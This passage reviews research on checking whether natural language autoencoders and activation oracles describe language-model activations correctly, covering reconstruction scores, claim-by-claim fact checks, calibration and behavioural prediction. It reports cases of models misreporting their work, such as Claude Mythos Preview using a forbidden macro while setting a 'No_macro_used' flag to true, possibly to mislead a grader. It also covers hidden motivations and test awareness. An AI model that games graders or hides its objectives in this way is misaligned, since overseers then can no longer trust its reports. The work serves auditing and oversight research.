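Reconstruction needs neither a reference explanation nor labelled data. Researchers train an activation oracle on questions whose answers they already know, which limits the available training data. They can train an NLA on any activation, and an auditor can compute the reconstruction error for any explanation, including one about something nobody had thought to ask about.

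The score is also somewhat related to usefulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation would contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Explanations did better on these tests as FVE rose during training. The relationship is less clear when comparing different NLAs. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two for smaller Claude models but did best on four of the five tests. Differences between the target models make this result hard to interpret.

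A high FVE at one layer also doesn't guarantee that the NLA can find information the model holds at other layers. In the auditing game, an NLA trained just before the middle of the model mentioned the hidden motivation, while NLAs trained two thirds of the way through did not. Reconstructing more layers may not help. Bazzani and Mossing had the reconstructor recover activations from five layers instead of one and found no clear benefit.

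*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that explanations can reconstruct well without being sensible. It varied the summaries used in the warm start for Qwen2.5-7B. An NLA that started from entirely implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as one that started from plausible statements, even though 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible. This is possible because the reconstructor only needs different activations to get recognisably different texts. If the verbalizer always described contracts as recipes, the reconstructor could learn to turn "recipe" into the activation for a contract.

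### Information that the mean leaves out

The score can also fail to reward a true and informative explanation. Lek and colleagues show that this can happen even with a perfect reconstructor. Many different activations can lead the verbalizer to write the same text *z*, and the reconstructor has to give one answer, *u*, for all of them. Since *h* and *u* both have length 1,

$$\lVert h-u\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2+\lVert u\rVert^2-2\,h\cdot u = 2-2\,h\cdot u$$

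Averaging over the activations that fit the text replaces *h* with their mean, *μ*(*z*). The expected error is then 2 − 2*μ*(*z*)·*u*, which is smallest when *u* points the same way as the mean:

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-u\rVert^2\mid z\big] = 2-2\,\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

The best possible score depends on the activations only through their mean. If a text rules out many activations but the mean of the remaining ones is the same, the score doesn't improve.

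Lek and colleagues illustrate this with activations that point right, left, up or down with equal probability, and a text that identifies the direction as horizontal. The table adds two texts for comparison.

| Text | Directions that fit | Mean | Lowest expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | right, left, up, down | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
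| "Right" | right | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" both eliminate half of the possibilities, but only "right or up" improves the score. Real activations are unlikely to cancel exactly, and the derivation doesn't show how often anything similar happens. The activations that fit a text such as "the reviewer has strong feelings about the film" might nearly cancel if the model represents praise and condemnation as roughly opposite directions.

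Their remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the explanation. It mixes the activation *x* with random noise *ε*:

$$x_t = a_t\,x + b_t\,\varepsilon, \qquad a_t^2+b_t^2=1$$

The reconstructor has to identify which part of the mixture is noise, which amounts to recovering the activation. An explanation helps if it rules out candidate activations that the mixture alone does not.

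Suppose the true direction is right, (1, 0), and the blurred copy, after correcting for scale, is (0.55, 0.5). With a noise ratio *b*/*a* of 0.6, right has a probability of 51% and up has 44%. The best estimate falls between them at (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The text "horizontal" rules out up, which moves the best estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the error to less than 0.01.

The verbalizer's reward adds up these errors over many levels of noise:

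$$R(h,z) = -\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big\lVert \varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\big\rVert^2\,d\lambda, \qquad \lambda=\log\frac{a^2}{b^2}$$

Here *ε̂* is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. Intermediate noise levels matter most, because with almost no noise the blurred copy reveals the activation regardless of the text, and with nothing but noise only the mean matters again. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" scores about log 2 higher than an uninformative text, which is the information gained by halving the possibilities.

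Lek and colleagues trained a Flow-NLA and an ordinary NLA on each of three open models. A language model then read the explanations and answered questions about properties of the source text. Its accuracy was 80.3% with Flow-NLA and 79.7% with the ordinary NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, 83.8% and 84.2% for Gemma-3-12B, and 78.4% and 77.5% for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Although accuracy was similar, Flow-NLA's explanations had fewer unsupported claims and fewer writing defects.

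The derivation doesn't predict that pattern. A reward that registers more information should, if anything, make explanations more informative, but these were about equally informative. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the runs limit how much they can attribute to the reward. They also note that the new reward still favours any wording that helps to predict the activation, whether or not the source supports it.

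### Changing one claim at a time

An explanation makes many claims, and a good overall score doesn't show which of them contributed to it. Dingeto tested this on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing single claims and reconstructing the activation again. The score in this study is a cosine similarity, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

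The floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations from other inputs. The original explanations scored 0.84. A language model then replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, and Dingeto counted the claim as grounded if the score fell by more than 0.05. Only about 32 of 1,517 claims (2.1%) met this standard. A threshold of 0.02 raised the share to 4.2%, and one of 0.10 lowered it to 1.6%.

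This test depends on precise edits. One editing model Dingeto tested changed only the target claim in just 68.4% of its edits. The other edits usually rewrote surrounding text too, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times too high. The model used for the 2% figure made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

Dingeto describes 2% as a lower bound because reconstruction is not very sensitive to individual pieces of content. In a control with a topic that the activation was known to encode, the method recovered the topic only 28% of the time, so it could easily miss a grounded claim. Dingeto gives more weight to a comparison using probes. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy and the general topic with about 18%. Many of the details were apparently missing from the activation. In that case, it is correct for the reconstruction to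 stay the same when a detail changes, but the verbalizer is also not penalized for inventing details.

Larger changes to the explanations show what the score does depend on.

| Change to the explanation | Adjusted score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The score mostly holds when the explanation is reworded, but not when its content words are removed, so it reflects the text's general meaning. The explanation also helps the reconstructor more than the prompt does. When Dingeto replaced the explanation with the prompt itself, the score was only 0.27, though this is partly because the reconstructor was trained on text in the style of explanations.

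Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.6, but deleted claims about the input instead of altering them. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the topic increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and they conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on individual claims.

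### Identifying an activation and judging an account of it

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* distinguishes two abilities that a reconstruction score conflates. Identification means matching an explanation to the right activation. Discrimination, which auditors need, means telling true from false explanations of the same activation. NLA training rewards only identification, since it never compares two explanations of the same activation.

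The study used the reconstructor of a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA as a stand-in for the auditor. The reconstructor turned each candidate account into a vector, and the account whose vector was closer to the true activation won. The true account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of activations from other conversations, eight for each of 40 conversations. It won 60.2% of the time against rivals that differed from it in a single claim, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so this second result is compatible with guessing.

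In one conversation, the explanation referred to trademark compliance, and the rival explanation changed only the word "trademark" to "copyright". On average, replacing one word moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation, and the movement was almost at right angles to that error, so it would increase the distance to only about 22.06 degrees.

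| Text that replaces the original explanation | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| Rival with one false claim | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase with every claim unchanged | 1.78° |
| Account of another conversation | 23.86° |

The reconstructor penalised new wording about thirty times as heavily as a false claim in the original wording. It also picked the matching activation out of 40 almost equally often with the falsified accounts (94.9% of the time) and the originals (95.0%).

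This test was easier than an auditor's task because the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer and the comparison used the true activation, which a human reader can't interpret. But the study assumed the NLA's original explanation was true. NLA explanations contain many false claims, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, where 50% is the best anyone could expect. This could account for part of the poor result. The study also covers only one NLA and only claims that someone could check against the conversation.

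### Sufficient text and correct descriptions

Šekrst and Geld argue that these failures follow from the nature of the test. Reconstruction shows that a text is sufficient to pick out an activation, but the text can still misdescribe what the activation does. In their example of a state described as softening bad news, the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" might be enough to reconstruct the activation. Deleting the part about bad news would then not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only to the extent that the new wording moves the reconstructed vector.

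Researchers can tell these versions apart by intervening on the model. Šekrst and Geld cite an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas was active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed it and activated a feature for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". If the description "Texas" had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed this way.

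Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that reconstruction guarantees faithfulness. They write that nothing in the objective requires an explanation to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. They treat explanations as hypotheses and offer other evidence for them, including interventions like the one that replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the carrot couplet. If Δ is the difference between the reconstructions of the edited and original explanations, the intervention changes the model's activation as follows, with *α* controlling the strength:

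$$h \;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

In the couplet, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" at strengths of 0.5 or more. Fewer than 80% of its completions ended with "mouse" or "house", partly because the text began to break down. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

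In the couplet experiment, Δ may simply make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a reward function that favoured even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and applied the resulting vector at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edited words don't name any number, so this is better evidence that the explanation had captured something that influences the choice.

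Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but question whether it is a belief about the reward. The added vector might have the same effect as telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. Steering would also produce the same response if the state were a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of output. In addition, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

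The other evidence for the explanations is that they agree with independent methods. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this account. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the explanations suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Features from sparse autoencoders also tended to support the explanations, although the explanations often made claims too specific for the features to confirm.

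These cases show that an NLA can suggest correct hypotheses that researchers might otherwise have missed. They don't show how often its hypotheses are correct, because the researchers selected the cases. Šekrst and Geld worry mainly about explanations that can't be checked independently. Auditors most want NLAs for finding hidden objectives and strategic deception, but a production model comes with no record of its true objectives to compare with the explanation.

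They propose using the reconstructor as the first stage of a check. An auditor would edit the part of an explanation that describes a state's purpose and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support that part, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Most claims may fail the first stage. In Dingeto's audit, about 98% of specific claims made too little difference to the reconstruction, although most of those claims were about details of the input, not the model's purposes.

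## Checking an explanation claim by claim

A reconstruction score gives one number for a whole explanation, although most explanations mix true and false claims. Summarization researchers faced the same problem, because a summary can give the right result for a match but name the wrong scorer. They dealt with it by checking each piece of a summary against the source text.

### Questions, entailment and atomic facts

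Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, have one model write questions whose answers are names or phrases in the summary. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source article. The score is the average word overlap (F1) between the two answers. In their example, a summary of a rugby match says that Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season, but the article credits Joel Moon. The summary also says that Ryan Hall went to Leeds for the first time, but the article gives no answer to the question about this. Of the three questions, only the one about the length of the team's unbeaten run gets the same answer from both texts.

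Across 235 news summaries, these scores correlated at 0.55 with human judgements of correctness, compared with 0.30 for BLEU-1 and 0.18 for ROUGE-2. On a dataset whose summaries paraphrase more freely, the correlation was only 0.17. Explanations of activations also describe a text more than they repeat it, so they may be as hard to check this way.

All the questions come from the summary, so omissions don't lower the score, and a copy of the article scores perfectly. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of such metrics, describes one that penalises omissions by also generating questions from the source and answering them from the summary.

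An entailment check uses a model trained on natural language inference to decide whether the source entails each statement, without using questions. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that entailment checks and question-based checks provide complementary information, and that a metric combining them does better than either alone.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the version that most studies of explanations now adapt. It splits a text *y* into a list *A* of atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and computes the share that a knowledge source *C* supports:

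$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbb{1}[\,a \text{ is supported by } C\,]$$

Annotators checked each fact in biographies written by three AI systems against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58%, meaning the share of its facts that Wikipedia supported. Its sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict per sentence would have been too crude. An automated version estimated the systems' scores with an error below 2%, but as with translation metrics, accuracy on a system's average doesn't guarantee accuracy on a single fact.

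The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions. Biographies satisfy them fairly well, but explanations of activations often don't satisfy the first two.

### One explanation, checked

Bazzani and Mossing applied an NLA for Qwen3-8B to a university event announcement. The closing lines mention Cornell gift cards and students who have completed three years of Korean courses, and break off at "the Korean Language Program would like to raise awareness of". The table splits part of the NLA's explanation into claims and shows how each compares with those lines.

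| Claim in the explanation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The text is about an event connected with Korean language study | supported | The lines describe one |
| The event is meant to raise awareness | supported | The last line gives this aim |
| The event is in the US | supported | Cornell gift cards imply it |
| A UC Berkeley student organisation is behind it | contradicted | The Korean Language Program is |
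| It promotes a club at Loyola Chicago | unsupported | No mention of a club or of Loyola |
| It involves Korean cultural lunches | unsupported | No mention of lunches |
| It is for Korean students from China | unsupported | No mention of China |
| The next words will concern Korean culture, the language or international students | not assessed | This is a prediction |

Three of the seven assessed claims have support, a rate of 43%. The other 57% are unsupported or contradicted.

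These percentages depend on debatable decisions. If the judge decides that gift cards don't establish a location, the share of bad claims rises from 57% to 71%. If the splitter combines the four bad claims into one, the share falls to 25%. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that different ways of splitting the same biographies gave different FActScores. With one method, the original text supported only 86% of the claims split from it. The paper recommends discarding any claim the original text doesn't support before the check, since the error is the splitter's.

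The treatment of unsupported claims matters as much. Bazzani and Mossing's own measure leaves out claims that the judge can't grade:

$$\text{claim accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{incorrect}}$$

If the judge labeled the three unsupported claims uncheckable, the explanation's claim accuracy would be 3/4, even though most of its details have no basis in the text. So rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same splitter, judge and rules.

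### Three judges with different inputs

An explanation can be useful even if few of its claims are supported. Lek and colleagues measure usefulness, support and writing quality separately, using three language-model judges that are each given only the input they need.

The utility judge receives the explanation and a multiple-choice question, but not the source text, so it can't answer by reading the source. It has three kinds of task:

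- identify properties of the source, such as its topic, sentiment, tense or language (12 tasks with 112 texts each)
- pick the true next 32 tokens from ten candidates (500 texts)
- predict whether the target model answered a user, refused or asked for clarification (248 conversations)

The source-support judge receives the source and the explanation. It splits the explanation into claims and labels each one supported, contradicted or unsupported. It must quote the source for the first two labels. Assertion risk is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted. In the Korean example, it is 57%. Confabulated token coverage is the share of the explanation's tokens that fall in unsupported or contradicted claims.

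The writing judge receives only the explanation. It counts unclear wording, conflicting statements, and repetition or filler. For the explanation that gave Jonn Hart three different real names, the source-support judge flagged the names and the writing judge the conflict between them.

The table gives results, in percent, for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The behaviour column shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible responses.

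| Target model | Source properties | Next tokens | Behaviour | Assertion risk | Token coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 65.1 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

The judge identified properties of the source with 79% to 86% accuracy from explanations in which more than three quarters of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. The Korean example suggests how this is possible. A reader who believed that explanation would be wrong about Berkeley, Loyola and the lunches, but could still say that the text is about Korean language study and promotes something. Picking the next tokens from ten candidates may also require little more than knowing the topic, which would explain why those scores are close to 100%.

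The assertion risks may make the NLAs look worse than they are on ordinary documents. Some of the sources are single sentences, such as the one about Jonn Hart, and an explanation of up to 150 tokens can easily contain more claims than one sentence could support. Unsupported claims also aren't necessarily false. The figures rely entirely on an automated judge, so its errors affect them.

### Which claims tend to be true

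Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for patterns that could help a reader decide which claims to believe. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from the explanations and grade how specific each claim was and whether the text supported it.

Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one thematic claim was that the content concerns records of the Joseon dynasty. A more specific claim was that a historical figure called Jungjong is named in the text, and the most specific claims included alleged quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, one explanation included a reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's official annals, which would have been a natural source for the text to mention but did not appear in it.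 A detail's fit with the topic is therefore only weak evidence that the detail is true.

Claims that recur at several token positions are also more likely to be true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim from the final one. Recurring claims had support more often. This check is easy and requires no access to the source text, but the ten explanations aren't independent evidence. They come from the same verbalizer and from activations that share much of their content, so an error the verbalizer tends to make would also recur.

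The reconstructor is less helpful because its response to deleted claims is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. A better-trained NLA does not necessarily make fewer mistakes either, since the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the Claude NLAs trained.

Confabulations by activation oracles can be harder to recognise than those by NLAs, because an oracle can draw on the question to make up a plausible story. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks. The oracle gave an unrelated rationale, that "C4YOURSELF" was a deliberately memorable name. An NLA gets no question, so no question can have suggested the topics it brings up.

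### True claims that say nothing

A tool could get all of its claims supported by making only safe ones. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the example "the model is processing text", which is true of every activation. Any true claim implies weaker true claims, so a tool can always replace "Korean language event" with "event", and "event" with "something happening".

In a realistic case from Bazzani and Mossing's paper, another NLA, which they had penalised for false claims throughout its training, described the same announcement as an "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation" and placed the event in a "likely university setting". This description avoids the errors of naming Berkeley or Loyola, but it also gives the reader less information.

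Informativeness can be measured by how few activations a claim is true of. If *μ*(*c*) is the share of activations for which claim *c* is true, *On the Monitorability* defines

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

With logarithms to base 2, "the model is processing text" is worth 0 bits because it is true of every activation (*μ* = 1). A claim that the text is about education is worth 4.3 bits if it is true of one activation in 20, and a claim that is true of one in 1,000 is worth about 10 bits. The values of independent claims add up. False claims can also have high values. For example, a false claim that the text is about a Korean club at Loyola Chicago would have a high value because very few activations come from such text. The measure is therefore meaningful only for claims that have already passed a check.

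Nobody can test a claim against every activation to find *μ*. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a substitute for *μ* for claims in biographies. It uses a list *H* of statements that are true of almost anyone in a biography, such as "this is a person" and "this person exists". A model estimates the probability of each claim *c* given *H*, and the claim's weight is −log *P*(*c* | *H*). For explanations of activations, the list might include "the text is in English" and "the model is predicting the next word".

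Jiang and colleagues developed their filter because language models could exceed 80% on FActScore and similar metrics with obvious or repetitive text. The filter selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another. Ten versions of "Biden is a human" then count at most once, with almost no weight. The filter also deals with texts that list every possibility. If a text says that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, one statement must be true, so the text scores 50% without the filter. The filter can select the combined claim that the coin landed both ways, which is false, so the score drops to 0. This would be useful for NLA explanations, which often list several alternatives.

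Bauer and colleagues report confabulation and vagueness separately in AObench. The hallucination score averages four tests:

- whether an answer avoids obvious errors
- whether it identifies the right problem domain
- whether it detects that the model lacks a key piece of information
- whether it gives the right numbers from an arithmetic problem

A separate score measures whether answers are concrete, specific to the problem and possible to prove wrong. When the researchers added their new training questions, confabulation at first got worse, which they attribute to the oracle making more specific claims. Later changes raised the score for avoiding confabulation from 68.8% to 84.6%. Across all the changes, the specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance. A single combined score might have made the new questions look like a failure at first, even though they also made the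 answers more specific.

### Comparing explanations of similar texts

An explanation can be specific and still leave out what a reader needs. Lek and colleagues test for this with pairs of similar texts that give different answers to the same question, such as the two sentences about Alice and Bob, with the question of who lent the book. The utility judge answers once with the explanation of the right text, *z*, and once with the explanation of the other text, *z′*, which serves as a hard negative. If *y* is the correct answer, the score is

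$$\log\frac{p(y\mid z)}{p(y\mid z')} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(y\mid z)}{p(y)}}_{\text{gain}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid z')}}_{\text{penalty}}$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer without any explanation. If both explanations mention only the lending of a book, the score is 0.

Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 without an explanation, 0.75 with the right explanation and 0.15 with the wrong one. Using natural logarithms, the gain is log(0.75/0.5) = 0.41 and the penalty is log(0.5/0.15) = 1.20, for a total of 1.61.

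The researchers built 658 such pairs and used them to test three NLAs they had trained. Late in training, the gain was between 0.31 and 0.49 and the penalty between 0.91 and 1.86. With two possible answers and a judge that starts at chance, the gain can't exceed log 2 (about 0.69), while the penalty has no upper limit. A high total may therefore come mainly from cases where the wrong explanation badly misled the judge. A high total still shows that explanations contain details specific to their own texts, but the gain better measures how much the right explanation helps.

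### Confidence

A confabulating tool would be more useful to an auditor who could tell which of its answers were likely to be right. One sign is whether the tool gives the same answer repeatedly. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word that a target model had learned to hide, and 46.6% of its answers were right. They then sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those answers were right.

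The filter reduces coverage. Out of 1,000 items, the oracle would get about 466 right without it. The filter keeps 194, of which 183 are right, so it discards roughly 280 correct answers along with more than 500 wrong ones. This may suit an auditor who needs a single reliable finding, but not an auditor who has to find every problem.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to obtain a confidence estimate. It used the same kind of task with 20 secret words and four oracles, and collected 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. An oracle without activations could be right at most one time in twenty, because its input would be the same for every word.

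1. Log probability uses the probability that the oracle assigned to its answer as it wrote it.
2. The bootstrap samples twenty answers and uses the share that agree with the most common one.
3. Self-report asks the oracle to write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100.
4. Label scoring asks the same question, but uses the probabilities of five fixed replies from "very low" to "very high".
5. Forced choice computes the probability of each of the 20 candidate words and picks the most probable.

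The researchers measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

If 100 answers have a confidence of 90% but only 60 are right, and another 100 have a confidence of 30% and 30 are right, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15. But an oracle with an accuracy of 41% could get an ECE of 0 by reporting 41% every time, and its confidence would not help anyone pick out the right answers. The AUC, with correct answers as the positive cases, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

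The table gives the range of results over the four oracles. The bootstrap uses a sampling temperature of 1, where temperature controls how varied the samples are.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Bootstrap | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Self-report | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Label scoring | 0.22–0.43 | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
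| Forced choice | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

An oracle's self-reported confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. Label scoring does better with the same question because it uses the probabilities of all five possible replies. "Very high" is nearly always the most likely reply, but its probability is lower when the answer is wrong.

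Forced choice is the most accurate method and the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. In free text, the oracles often wrote "secret", "password" or nothing. When the researchers limited the answers to the 20 candidates, the oracles chose the right word in a third to a half of the same cases, so they had information that their written answers did not reveal. However, forced choice always returns a word from the list. If the right answer is missing, the probabilities still add up to 1, so a wrong candidate may get a high probability.

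The best method therefore depends on what the auditor already knows. Torrielli and colleagues recommend forced choice if the auditor has a list of possible answers, and the bootstrap if not. Five secret words with known answers are enough to tune the bootstrap's temperature. If the auditor has more labelled examples, a rescaled log probability works about as well as the bootstrap and needs one answer instead of twenty. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective has neither a list nor labelled examples. In that case, the order in which to check the oracle's answers matters more than exact probabilities, and both the bootstrap and log probability provide a reasonable order.

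Agreement between samples has only been tested this way on single words, which are easy to compare. Using it on an NLA's paragraphs would first require matching claims between samples. Checking agreement also can't reveal an error that the tool makes consistently.

A different problem with yes-or-no questions is that an oracle can favor one answer. Bauer and colleagues tested whether an oracle could tell if a model's answer was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. The oracle tended to answer "No" whatever the question, and it had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. Suppose it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.25 in three sycophantic cases and 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 in three non-sycophantic cases. "No" is the more likely answer in all six, so the accuracy is 50%. But if each sycophantic case is paired with each non-sycophantic one, the sycophantic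 case has the higher probability in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89.

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 would make five of the six answers right. AUC is therefore the fairer measure of whether the oracle's output contains the information. Bauer and colleagues also found that AUC depends less on how they phrased the question. An auditor who needs a verdict on one case still has to choose a threshold, which requires examples with known answers.

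### Claims that the input text can't settle

A check against the source text covers only claims about that text. Lek and colleagues exclude predictions of future text and claims about hidden computation from both of their support measures. Predictions are easier to check than claims about hidden computation. For one of their training rewards, Bazzani and Mossing sampled four continuations of each text and had a judge compare the NLA's predictions with them.

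Checking the transcript can't settle claims about the model's motives. In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the instructions prohibited macros, but Claude Mythos Preview used one and also set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. Anyone can find the macro and the variable in the transcript, but the model's output contains no reasoning about a grader, so the transcript can't confirm or refute the claim that matters most to an auditor.

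*On the Monitorability* points out that activations can help a reader who already has the transcript only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. Source checks therefore test an NLA on the claims for which an auditor needs it least. Good or bad results on these claims may not carry over to others. An activation might lose a person's name but keep the model's plan, so an NLA whose explanations contain made-up names could still describe plans correctly. Another explanation might give the right topic but a made-up motive.

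Šekrst and Geld make a similar objection to the evidence that NLAs detect when a model suspects it is being tested. The explanations mentioned tests less often after researchers made the prompts more realistic. But an activation that represented only the prompt's artificial style, or the format of a benchmark, would change in the same way. An explanation could therefore describe the prompt accurately and change as expected with every edit, but still be wrong that the model believes it is being tested.

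## Predicting the model's behaviour from the explanation

An explanation of a model's motive implies what the model would do in other circumstances. If a model set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true in order to mislead a grader, it should do so less often when the prompt makes clear that nobody will grade the work. Researchers can run the changed prompt many times and count how often the model still sets the variable to true. This tests claims that reading a transcript can't settle, without requiring anyone to know what an activation contains.

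### Counterfactual simulatability

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score called counterfactual simulatability, which measures how well a reader can use an explanation to infer the model's answers to related inputs, known as counterfactuals. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The reader will expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader.

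When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that people in Morocco seldom eat pork for religious reasons. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no". The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it would lead a reader to expect "yes" to the second question.

To score an explanation, a language model first writes about ten counterfactuals that the explanation seems to cover. Readers then infer the target model's answer to each one, or declare that the explanation doesn't imply an answer. If *C*\* is the set of counterfactuals for which the reader infers an answer, *h*(*x′*) is the inferred answer and *o*(*x′*) is the model's actual answer, then

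$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbb{1}[\,h(x')=o(x')\,]$$

If the reader can infer six of the ten answers and the model's answers match five of those six inferences, precision is 5/6, or 0.83. A second measure, generality, is 1 minus the average similarity between the counterfactuals in *C*\*. It is higher for "humans do not eat meat" than for "Muslims do not eat pork", because the broader statement applies to more kinds of question.

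Readers can disagree about what an explanation implies. Given an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans, some annotators thought they could predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" and others did not. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to infer an answer only if the explanation entails one, and to use their own knowledge only for what the explanation leaves out. Annotators still agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50 on yes-or-no questions). GPT-4 agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.49), so it could replace them.

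To test the score, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, on questions it normally got right. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score detects bad explanations. Ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, so training a model to write explanations people like may not make its behaviour more predictable.

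A precision of 80% is hard to interpret by itself, because a reader may predict many of the answers correctly without the explanation. Anyone who knows that GPT-4 is usually right about birds can predict its answer about penguins. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore has people and language models predict the answers before and after reading the explanation, and measures the uplift, which is the difference between the two scores.

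### Explanations that give away the answer

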